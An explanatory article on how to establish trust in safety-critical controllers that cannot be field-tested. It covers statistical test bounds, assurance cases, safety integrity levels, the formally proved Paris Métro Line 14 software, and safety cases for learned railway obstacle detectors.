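# Evidence standards for trusting an AI controller that cannot be tested in the field

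## Why field testing cannot settle the question, and what other evidence there is

A controller is the part of a system that repeatedly reads sensors and decides what the actuators do. A modern cruise control, for example, measures the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead many times a second, and uses these to set the throttle and brakes. In older designs, an engineer wrote the rule for doing this, such as keeping a two-second gap and braking harder the further the gap falls short. In a learned policy, the rule comes from training. A program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network over many simulated or recorded drives until the braking scores well, without anyone writing down when the car will brake.

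Either kind of cruise control works in a closed loop, so its actions change what it observes next. If it brakes a little late, the next measurement shows a shorter gap. A small error can put the car in a situation that was rare in the training drives, where the next decision may be worse. Checking each decision separately against a right answer, as one might for a program that labels photographs, is therefore not enough. The direct way to find out whether errors build up is to let the controller drive and observe the results.

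Some controllers cannot be tested in the field before they are used, or cannot be tested for long enough to matter. The failures may be too rare. Regulators want catastrophic failures in an airliner to happen less than once in a billion hours, and no test programme lasts that long. The test may itself cause harm. For example, a doctor could learn how an insulin controller handles a grossly wrong glucose reading only by endangering a patient. Or a field test may be impossible because the satellite is already in orbit or the fusion plant has not been built. A controller can face several of these obstacles at once. Rarity deserves attention first because it limits what a field test can show even when the test is safe and legal.

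### The failure-free test bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each unit of use (a mile, an hour, a flight), and that the units are independent. The chance that it gets through n units without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p has to collect a clean record so long that a system failing at rate p would produce it less than 5% of the time:

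(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 units without failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did this kind of arithmetic for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a 10-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single copy on test would take 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce a first failure. The 95% bound requires three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler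 and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so if each were allowed a higher failure rate, the combined risk would soon lead to crashes.

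Butler and Finelli tried some obvious ways to shorten the testing, including running tests faster than real time. This helps when a controller makes decisions infrequently. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 10¹⁰ hours shrink to 1.32 years. A flight controller makes ten or more decisions a second, so this saves no time. Computers have become far cheaper since, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The doubt is then whether the software that feeds in the test cases and the "oracle" that judges each answer are correct.

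Another approach is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from a real program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it predicted the required failure rate. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and leave many that rarely cause any.

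Redundancy cannot replace testing, because one would need the same test to confirm that the particular versions of a program in use fail independently at the level required. If three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system goes with the majority, then independent failures would coincide on about three inputs in 10¹². But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, even when they work separately.

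The same bound applies on the road. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark for self-driving cars. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. (Waymo's driverless service has since driven a distance of that order, but while already carrying the public.) One death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. A short driving test like the one learners take cannot replace this mileage because, as RAND has pointed out, it can demonstrate basic skills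 but not safety performance.

These figures depend heavily on which failure one counts. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months, to show that it matches the human injury rate. A developer can therefore learn quite soon whether its cars crash too often while still knowing almost nothing about how often they kill people.

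### What a clean record takes for granted

The derivation used a single p for every unit of use, which implicitly assumes that both the system and its environment stay the same throughout the test and afterwards.

Software changes over time. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If its maker releases a new version every month and only the current version's miles count, a month without a death supports an upper bound of about 160 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Most engineers would call that count too harsh, since an update usually leaves most of a program unchanged. But counting the old miles requires an argument that the new version is no worse than the old, and the old miles are no evidence for that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a bad fix can do unbounded harm, and they see no way to regain confidence except to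 run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Bayesian methods can add earlier evidence to the count, provided that someone can justify how much it should weigh. That is harder to justify for a learned policy, because retraining can change every number in the network at once, so developers may no longer be able to argue that they changed only one module.

Reliability also depends on the environment. Littlewood and Strigini note that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular place and use. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If 1% of those 275 million fatality-free miles were in snow, the bound on the death rate for driving in general would stand, but the bound for snow alone would be a hundred times weaker, at about 109 deaths per 100 million miles. The weaker bound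 would start to matter if the cars moved to a snowier city.

Engineers deal with a changing environment by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, for which they intend the system. The environment can still change, but the domain lets people notice when the system has left the conditions its record covers. Each extension, such as to night driving or a new city, then needs its own evidence. The death rate used for comparison also changes. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

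### Five other kinds of evidence

If a field test before release cannot carry the case, something else has to. The candidates observe quite different things.

| Evidence | What people do | What they observe | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the controller against a computer model of its surroundings | Closed-loop behaviour in as many situations as computing time allows, fatal ones included | The model matches reality where it matters, and the chosen situations cover those that will occur |
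| Digital twin | Simulate one particular physical system, using measurements to keep the simulation in step with it | How that one machine or patient would probably respond | The measurements capture what matters, and the model holds for actions nobody has yet tried on the original |
| Shadow mode | Run the controller on live inputs while another controller or a person acts, and record what it would have done | Its decisions on real inputs, and where they differ from those of whoever is in charge | The inputs would have been much the same had it been in charge, and someone can tell which decision was right |
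| Formal verification | Prove mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property | Every input in a stated range, within the model | The model and the property fit the real system, and the proof is sound |
| Staged autonomy | Widen the controller's authority or conditions of use step by step | Real closed-loop behaviour within the present limits | The next step is enough like the last, and a failure at the present step is tolerable |

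Of these, simulation does the most to avoid the obstacles to field testing. It can run a million near-collisions overnight without hurting anyone, even for a spacecraft that nobody has built. But its results depend on the model. Engineers call the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the physical system the sim-to-real gap. They use "credibility" to mean how far one can rely on a simulation's results for a particular decision. A simulator may be good enough to compare two braking rules on dry asphalt but useless for predicting deaths per mile.

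Shadow mode removes the danger of field testing, but the system still has to encounter a one-in-a-billion event before anyone can see how it would have responded. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the system's decisions don't affect what happens next. When a shadowed cruise control would have braked late, the human driver brakes on time, and the record doesn't show what the late braking would have caused.

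Unlike the other kinds of evidence, formal verification does not rely on counting. A proof covers every case in its range, however rare, so the 3/p arithmetic does not apply to the property proved. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) doubted that proofs alone could deliver extreme reliability. Their more basic reason, which still seems right, is that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ from that description. Bridge designers handle the same problem by adding a safety margin. It is much less clear what a margin would be for software, where the input that causes a failure need not be extreme.

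Staged autonomy is the only entry in the table where the controller acts on the real system. Kalra and Paddock show that pre-release mileage cannot be sufficient, and they suggest pilot studies with shared liability and rules that regulators revise as they learn. This is a reasonable way to address harm, since early stages can limit the damage. It helps less with rare events, because each stage supplies only as many miles or hours as it lasts. Engineers who trust many small steps also assume that small changes have small effects. Littlewood and Strigini warn that some large programs reach a plateau after many fixes, where the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better.

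### Assurance cases

No single kind of evidence is sufficient, so someone has to explain how the different kinds together support the conclusion. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each claim it does not break down further. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, illustrate this with an electrical product. The product is safe if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Each step may hold only under assumptions, for example that currents stay below a certain level, and the case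 includes those assumptions too.

The cruise control allows a fragment with numbers in it (invented, but the physics is ordinary):

- Claim: on a dry motorway, at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car does not run into a vehicle that was travelling at the same speed and brakes ahead of it.
- Argument: the car travels 15 metres before its brakes act, if that takes half a second, and 75 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The vehicle ahead, braking at 8 m/s², needs 56 metres. So a gap of 34 metres is enough, provided that the controller always keeps it and always brakes in time.
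- Evidence: a proof that the controller commands full braking in time, for every speed and gap in the range; simulated drives in which it keeps the gap; and track tests of the brakes.
- Assumptions: the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s², the distance sensor is accurate, and nobody cuts in closer than 34 metres.

Most drivers will immediately object to the last assumption, which is largely why it is written down. The fragment also makes it easy to trace the effects of a change. On a wet road the car might brake at only 5 m/s². If the vehicle ahead has better tyres and still brakes at 8 m/s², the necessary gap grows to 49 metres. The proof about the braking command is still valid, but the claim is now false. Adler and Kläs propose building such assumptions into the running system, so that it can raise an alarm when one stops holding.

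A well-made safety case can still be wrong, and even a small chance of that can add more risk than the case itself predicts. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models achieve an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who cannot tell which model is which accepts a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, nearly all of it from the 10% of models whose safety cases were wrong.

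### Safety integrity levels

Much of industry sets the required strength of evidence by safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. The grades come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that also underlies separate standards for cars, process plants and other sectors. A SIL applies to a single function, such as "stop the train before a red signal", not to a whole computer. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the numerical targets, which differ according to how often the function has to act. The last column below applies the failure-free bound to the upper limit of each hourly range.

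| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

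Running a few hundred units for some weeks could be enough to show that they meet SIL 1. Nobody demonstrates SIL 4 that way before release, though many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, even though another part states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by such testing.

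The standard relies on development methods where testing falls short. Lundteigen explains that a higher SIL brings stricter demands on hardware, software, tools and procedures. For example, the standard highly recommends computer-aided checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4, but not at SIL 1 and 2. These practices are sensible, but that does not show they produce the failure rate the standard lists beside them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on what reliability they could infer from following it.

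The methods in IEC 61508 are hard to apply to learned policies. The current edition dates from 2010, and Lundteigen reads it as not permitting artificial intelligence at all. It calls for a correct specification, but a trained network's specification is implicit in its data. It also calls for simple, predictable software that a reviewer can check, and nobody can review a network's weights the way they review code. Voting at the IEC on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date.

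*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft first part of the standard from BSI, the British standards body, sorts software into technology classes. Class I is roughly what existing safety standards can already handle, and the draft applies to it directly. Class II is software for which those standards fall short but other suitable methods exist. For this class the draft requires a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, one part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The draft's scope offers no route for class III software. How the draft treats a given network will therefore depend on the class assessors put it in.

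A system can also be designed so that the network itself does not have to meet a SIL. The technical report on which this work builds (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that only runs equipment while a conventional safety function guards it. One arrangement of the second kind is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component monitors the controller and overrides it when a safety limit is near. In the cruise control, this might be a few lines of code that apply the brakes whenever the gap falls below a fixed minimum, whatever the network commands. That code would then have to meet the SIL, along with the distance sensor and brakes it relies on.

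## Paris Métro Line 14: a train controller proved correct before it ran

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport International, now part of Siemens, built the control system (project name Météor) for RATP, the city's transport operator. Matra's engineers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which programmers turn a mathematical specification into code step by step and prove each step correct.

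That software, about a third of the program, starts and stops the trains and opens and closes the train and platform doors. It runs on computers in the trains, along the track and at line level, and each computer repeats its calculations every 350 milliseconds. The trains report their positions, and the trackside computers send each automatic train a "target", a point it must not pass. The line also had to accommodate trains with human drivers, who can run through a stop signal, so the collision software had to be designed without assuming that every train would obey.

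### What tests had missed

RATP's doubts about testing came from an earlier system, SACEM, which let trains run closer together on the RER A suburban line. In *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, Chartier (2007) calls it the first safety-critical computing system in railways. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) recounts that track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after SACEM's makers had finished validating the software with tests. Experts, including the mathematician Jean-Raymond Abrial, then restated the specification in formal notation and checked the code against it. According to Bonvoisin, they found and corrected about 20 unsafe scenarios before SACEM entered passenger service in 1989.

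This was very expensive, because nobody had written the program with proof in mind. For Line 14, RATP paid from 1993 for the development of Atelier B, a software toolkit for Abrial's new B method, and in 1995 it required Matra to use the method from the start.

### From an invariant to code

A B development begins with a short mathematical model. The model has variables that describe the state, an invariant (a statement about the variables that must always hold) and operations that change the variables. Railway signalling has an obvious candidate for an invariant: a block, which is a section of track, holds at most one train at a time. A toy line might have 20 blocks in a row and a few trains, all running in the same direction:

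- Variable: pos(t), the block where train t is.
- Invariant: if t and u are different trains, then pos(t) ≠ pos(u).
- Operation advance(t): permitted only if block pos(t) + 1 exists and no train is in it. Then pos(t) increases by 1.

From such a text, Atelier B works out the proof obligations, the statements that someone has to prove. The starting positions must satisfy the invariant, and every operation must preserve it:

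invariant before, and the operation's condition, and its effect ⟹ invariant after

For advance(t) this is easy. Trains that did not move were in different blocks before and still are. The operation's condition ensures that the train that moved entered a block with no other train in it. So no sequence of moves, however long, can put two trains in one block. If the programmer had forgotten the condition, the obligation would be false, because t could move into a block occupied by u, and the proof would fail at that operation.

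The next step is refinement, which brings the model closer to something a computer can run. Suppose the trackside computer knows only which blocks are occupied. The programmer writes a second model with a table of true-or-false values, and a further invariant to link it to the first:

occupied[b] is TRUE exactly when some train t has pos(t) = b

To move a train out of block b, the new operation checks that occupied[b+1] is FALSE, sets it to TRUE, and sets occupied[b] to FALSE. The programmer must prove that the first model permits every move this code makes, and that the link between the models still holds afterward. Marking block b as free is correct only if no second train was in it, which the original invariant guarantees.

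In a real project, engineers repeat this until the model contains only integers, true-or-false values, tables and ordinary instructions. A tool then translates the model into a programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada.

A small example by Dollé (2007), a Siemens engineer writing in the magazine *Le Rail*, shows the kind of error a proof can expose. A train must brake if any part of it is in a forbidden zone. The train covers the points from a to b and the zone runs from c to d, so the refined version compares these four numbers. One branch leaves the brake off when b ≤ c, and Dollé leaves its proof as an exercise for the reader. The branch is wrong when b = c, because the front of the train is then on the first point of the zone, where the specification requires braking. Changing ≤ to < fixes it. The error may have been deliberate or a mistake, but a tester would notice it only by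 trying that exact value, while anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on it.

The block example treats trains as having no length and jumping from one block to the next. A real train straddles two blocks for several seconds, and the toy code would mark the first as free while the last carriage was still in it. Every proof obligation holds despite this flaw, so finding it takes someone who knows trains.

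### The figures and who reports them

The B models for Line 14 ran to about 115,000 lines, which the tool translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. (RATP sometimes gives 150,000 lines of Ada, which includes data about the track.) The models produced 27,800 proof obligations, and Matra proved all of them. The software found most of the proofs automatically, but engineers had to guide it through the remaining 8.1%, or about 2,250 proofs. This took 7.1 person-months, according to Abrial in *Formal Methods*. On a later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, the share of proofs that needed guidance fell to 3.3%, even though the program was nearly twice as long.

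Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, either in the remaining tests or in operation since 1998. They work for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B. Dollé reports the same for the developer, and Bonvoisin, writing for the customer, RATP, said in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. All of them had a stake in the method's success, though RATP would also have had to deal with any failures.

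*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes a second validation, which RATP's own team carried out with different methods from Matra's. The team ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. During development it raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, and it found many errors in the data describing the track. The anomalies don't necessarily contradict ClearSy's account, which covers only the period after the proof was complete. Boulanger and Gallardo don't say how many were found in that period. The 400 criticisms matter more here because the proofs start from the specifications. The clean record therefore reflects this team's work as well as the proofs.

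The record is also far too short to show that the line meets the target Dollé gives for such a system, fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. From 1998 to 2020 the line accumulated about 190,000 hours, nights included. Even if each of 17 trains is counted separately, the 3/p rule gives an upper bound of roughly 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a thousand times the target.

RATP's later experience is better evidence of what proof adds. From 2010 it applied proof to finished software from other suppliers and, according to Bonvoisin, each time found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed. Meanwhile, Siemens has adapted the Line 14 product for many other lines, and around 100 metro lines use an Alstom product with code generated from B (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*).

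### The coded processor

A proof about a program does not cover the machine that runs it. Electrical interference, which is strong on railways, can flip a bit in memory, and a compiler can turn correct Ada into faulty machine code. Line 14 guards against both with a coded processor, a technique that engineers had developed for SACEM. It stores every safety-relevant variable X as a pair of numbers, the ordinary value XF and a check value XC:

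XC = −(2ᵏ · XF mod A) + BX + D

Here A is a large constant, BX is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations that produced it, and D changes every cycle. Adding 2ᵏ · XF mod A to XC should give BX + D for any value of X.

As a small example, let A = 97, 2ᵏ = 128, BX = 20 and D = 3. If XF is 5, then 5 × 128 = 640, 640 mod 97 is 58, and XC is −58 + 20 + 3 = −35. If interference then turns the 5 into a 7, the remainder becomes 896 mod 97 = 23. The check gives 23 − 35 = −12 instead of BX + D = 23, which exposes the error. With A = 97, about one random error in 97 would go undetected. In the real system A is around 10¹⁴, so the chance is about 10⁻¹⁴.

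The signature catches subtler faults. When a program adds X and Y, the signature of the result follows from those of X and Y, so a tool can precompute it from the source code. If the processor subtracts instead, or fetches the wrong variable, the signature differs. A value that the program failed to update carries an old D. At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe device compares the signatures, and if they differ, it forces all outputs into their restrictive state.

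The compiler then needs no certification, provided that it and the signature tool never make matching mistakes. Dollé justifies this assumption by saying that the two were developed independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution about such arguments, but matching mistakes seem much less likely here because a compiler and a signature tool do different jobs, while the 27 programs in the experiment all did the same one.

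Dollé sets out the whole chain as Siemens ran it in 2007:

| From | To | What Siemens relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Abstract B model | Review and functional tests |
| Abstract B model | Concrete B model | Proof |
| Concrete B model | Ada code | Two independent translation tools |
| Ada code | Behaviour of the running computer | Coded processor |

Proof covers one of the four links. It also depends on the software running at constant intervals, which the engineers assumed because B cannot express real time. They relied on the hardware to keep the intervals constant.

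### What made the proof possible

The coded processor can respond so crudely to an error because a metro has a safe state. According to Chartier, the main safety measure is to stop all trains and cut the traction power, which can be done without first diagnosing the error. A learned policy driving the same trains would have the same safe state, since it is a property of the railway. But the system would still have to detect when to stop, and a neural network that has misread its surroundings may give no sign of the mistake.

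The sealed track is also a feature of the line itself. Platform doors keep people off the track, and the trains are of known types, so engineers could model the surroundings, including human drivers, along with the software. A learned policy on Line 14 would have the same protection. But railways mostly want learned components for tasks that Line 14 avoids, such as using a camera to spot obstacles on open track.

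The system's state also consists of relatively few quantities, each with a physical meaning. Lecomte and colleagues list integers for the braking calculation, true-or-false values for the signalling and tables of integers for the track. Some learned policies have inputs this simple, and researchers have proved properties of small networks of that kind. But a camera image is a huge array of brightness values, none of which means "stop signal". Refinement also needs intermediate versions between the specification and the code. Training a network produces none, however simple its inputs, so any proof has to start from the finished network.

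Finally, the safety properties can each be stated in a sentence. One of Chartier's examples is that if a train is moving towards a switch and the signal is green, the switch must not move. We can require the same of a learned policy, because the rule concerns trains and switches, not how the controller decides. This doesn't work for perception, because nobody has a formula for what a stop signal looks like in the rain.

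In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined a steering system for a train in a shunting yard with a neural network that read the signals. They had verified the steering system in B on the assumption of perfect perception. A safety shield in the B model stored the positions of all signals and stopped the train if the network detected none where one should be. In 500 simulated runs with the shield, 17% still ended in a safety-critical situation. Adding a conventional image check that discards doubtful detections raised this to 37%, because it also discarded correct ones. With neither safeguard, no run was dangerous, but only because the network falsely detected stop signals, which halted every train near the start. This was a demonstrator that used still images from videos, so the percentages are weak evidence about real trains.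 But the theorem about the steering system remained true even in the dangerous runs, because it assumed perfect perception.

ClearSy proposes a different design, which splits the work between a neural network and a formally proved controller. In Lecomte's *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (2025), the network predicts where the track runs in an image, and the controller checks the prediction against physical and geometric constraints. Lecomte presents the work as a proof of concept. ClearSy's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) claims that safety then depends only on the controller. That seems too strong unless every dangerous mistake also violates one of these constraints. A wrong path with the right gauge and a plausible curve would presumably pass the check.

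Learned policies are also harder to repair. When a proof fails in B, the programmer can see which operation breaks which invariant and fix that operation. Retraining a network doesn't allow such a local fix. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use information from a failed verification to change the policy only in the situations at fault, leaving the rest unchanged. Their method is for one special design, a learned controller that compiles into a logic circuit.

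Machine learning is easier to use for writing the models. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts models in Event-B, the variant of B for whole systems. A proof tool can check these drafts as strictly as it checks a person's. People like RATP's second team still have to judge whether a draft captures what the railway needs.

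## A driverless regional train: a safety case for a learned obstacle detector

Line 14 doesn't need an obstacle detector because platform doors keep people off its track. A regional line has level crossings, footpaths and trees that fall in storms, and the driver watches for obstacles from all of them. On a driverless train, the equipment has to detect them instead. As with stop signals, nobody has a formula for recognising a person, a cow or a fallen branch in a camera image, so developers train neural networks on examples.

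The detector is a perception component that reports whether something is on the track ahead. A controller uses the report to decide whether to brake. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska propose keeping the two strictly separate, so that engineers could write the controller by conventional methods and certify it under existing rail standards. But, as in the simulated shunting yard, a proof that the controller is correct would not help if the detector missed something.

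### Three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

European law gives a railway developer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly and checking it against a limit. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find problems with all three when the system includes a learned detector. No generally accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning, in rail or any other industry.

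Driverless metros offer little basis for comparison on obstacle detection because they run on protected track. The other candidate is the human driver. A simple assumption of one driver error per 1,000 hours would set a demanding standard. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a study of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues (2024), in which drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Braking distance probably explains much of this. A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs more than 550 metres to stop, and a person may step onto the track much closer than that.

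If the driver is the benchmark, a detector could miss many obstacles and still do as well. Thomas and Conrad think this might justify much lower targets, if the data prove reliable and authorities and the public accept the argument. However, the 30% figure covers seeing and stopping together, so it is not a precise measure of detection alone. Drivers also notice things that an obstacle detector does not look for. Haxthausen and colleagues give the example of the sound of a rail breaking.

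Explicit estimates vary widely. Depending on the driving function, Braband and colleagues (2023), whom Thomas and Conrad cite, arrived at levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, the highest only in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn, which built on that work, settled on a 1% chance of failure on demand, so the detector may miss one obstacle in a hundred. For freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) allows 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3.

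Comparing these two targets requires knowing how often the detector faces a demand. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands a day, counting both obstacles and badly degraded images, such as those caused by thick fog. At that rate, a 1% miss rate produces about 8 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, more than 8,000 times their limit. The targets would agree if a demand came once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years of continuous running. Gleirscher and colleagues give no source for their figure, and Thomas and Conrad treat obstacle frequency as an open question.

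A team could stage 300 obstacles with dummies on a test track. By the 3/p rule, detecting all 300 would give 95% confidence that the detector meets the 1% target, but only for obstacles and conditions like those staged.

### Machine learning in the rail software standards

Ordinary rail software has a code of practice. EN 50126 covers the safety life cycle of a whole railway system. EN 50128 covered the software for control and signalling until EN 50716 replaced it in November 2023.

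Milburn and Erskine (2019) write that IEC 61508, the general standard, makes AI "positively not recommended" above SIL 1. Haxthausen and colleagues cite Erskine for a stronger claim, that the standards of the time expressly forbade AI above that level. On EN 50128 itself, Haxthausen and colleagues report only that it and its companion standards offer no guidance on verifying functions that rely on machine learning.

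In EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC rates machine learning "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Developers may still use it if they give their reasons in the quality assurance plan, but they take on a heavier burden of proof. The assessor must accept any combination of techniques that CENELEC has approved, and checks only that the developers applied it correctly, but may refuse any other combination.

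In an annex, CENELEC names four problems that it is not confident existing or emerging techniques can solve:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the network has learned the right function
- preventing small changes to an image from completely changing the answer

CENELEC's draft amendment of April 2026, *Railway Applications*, keeps the rating and the list, and mostly adds guidance on using AI in development tools. The regulators are also still learning. The French rail safety authority, EPSF, states in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a first note on when it could authorise learned models, that it has no expertise in machine learning.

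### Why the usual software checks fail

Thomas and Conrad describe three checks that work for ordinary code but not for a neural network. Their analysis follows Dmitriev and colleagues (2021), who studied the certification of learned systems in aircraft.

One problem is traceability. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the line that applies the brakes below a minimum gap and name the requirement it implements. No single part of a neural network implements the requirement to recognise a person on the track. Meeting that requirement depends on a great many parameters, which the network also uses to meet every other requirement.

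Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a program brakes only if an object is wider than 30 centimetres, and the testers try only narrow objects. The coverage report will show that the braking instruction never ran. A typical neural network has hardly any such branches, because every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Testing it on a single photograph of empty track can therefore give nearly full coverage, although nobody has tested the detector on an obstacle.

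Human review of the weights is not possible either, though testing can take over part of that job.

Thomas and Conrad favour a proposal by Schleiss and colleagues (2022) to divide the operational design domain into many small pieces, such as a person at 300 metres in rain at dusk. Each piece gets its own requirement, training images and tests. This restores some traceability, but structural coverage still has no accepted substitute. The number of tests also grows quickly. Ten kinds of object, five distances, six kinds of weather and four kinds of lighting make 1,200 pieces, and showing a 1% miss rate in each would take about 360,000 images in total, with no misses.

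Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring a network to "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, or perhaps to a first level of safety integrity. To go higher, developers have to combine the network with a second detector of a different kind, a comparison with a map, or an independent checker like the one ClearSy proposes.

### The safe.trAIn method

Researchers in the safe.trAIn project took a less direct approach, listing the known ways learned components go wrong and looking for evidence against each one. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the result for a driverless regional train, with 22 "AI safety concerns" ranging from poor documentation to inaccurate labels.

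The safe.trAIn team could have relied on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a general method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. AMLAS follows the life cycle of a learned component and provides argument patterns that connect a safety goal to the evidence developers must produce along the way. It makes no assumptions about how the component might fail. Zeller and Schnitzer point to a case where researchers applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for cars. The argument became huge even for a very restricted operational design domain, and it was unclear whether it was complete. The safe.trAIn team used AMLAS as one basis for its development process but took the content of the argument from its own list of concerns.

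In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) work through three concerns for one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. For each concern, they set more specific goals, turn these into "verifiable requirements" that are either true or false, and choose measurements to determine which.

The concern about synthetic data shows how this works. Photographs of accidents are scarce, so developers also train and test on artificial images, which may differ from real ones in ways that matter to the network. Schnitzer and colleagues set two requirements:

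- Performance: |score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε. The score divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct label mark as track by the number that either of them marks. If they share 9,000 pixels out of 10,000, the score is 0.9.
- Internal processing: the patterns of activity inside the network must be similar for real and synthetic images, again up to a threshold.

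They added the second requirement because the first depends heavily on which images the team happens to compare. Both requirements are still limited, because developers can measure the gap only where they have both real and synthetic images, and they use synthetic images because real ones are missing. Close agreement on ordinary scenes is weak evidence about scenes such as a person lying on the track at night.

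To address label errors, Schnitzer and colleagues start with the instructions given to the people who mark the images, since one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. They also suggest training two copies of the network, one with correct labels and one with deliberate errors in the labels, to see how much the errors matter.

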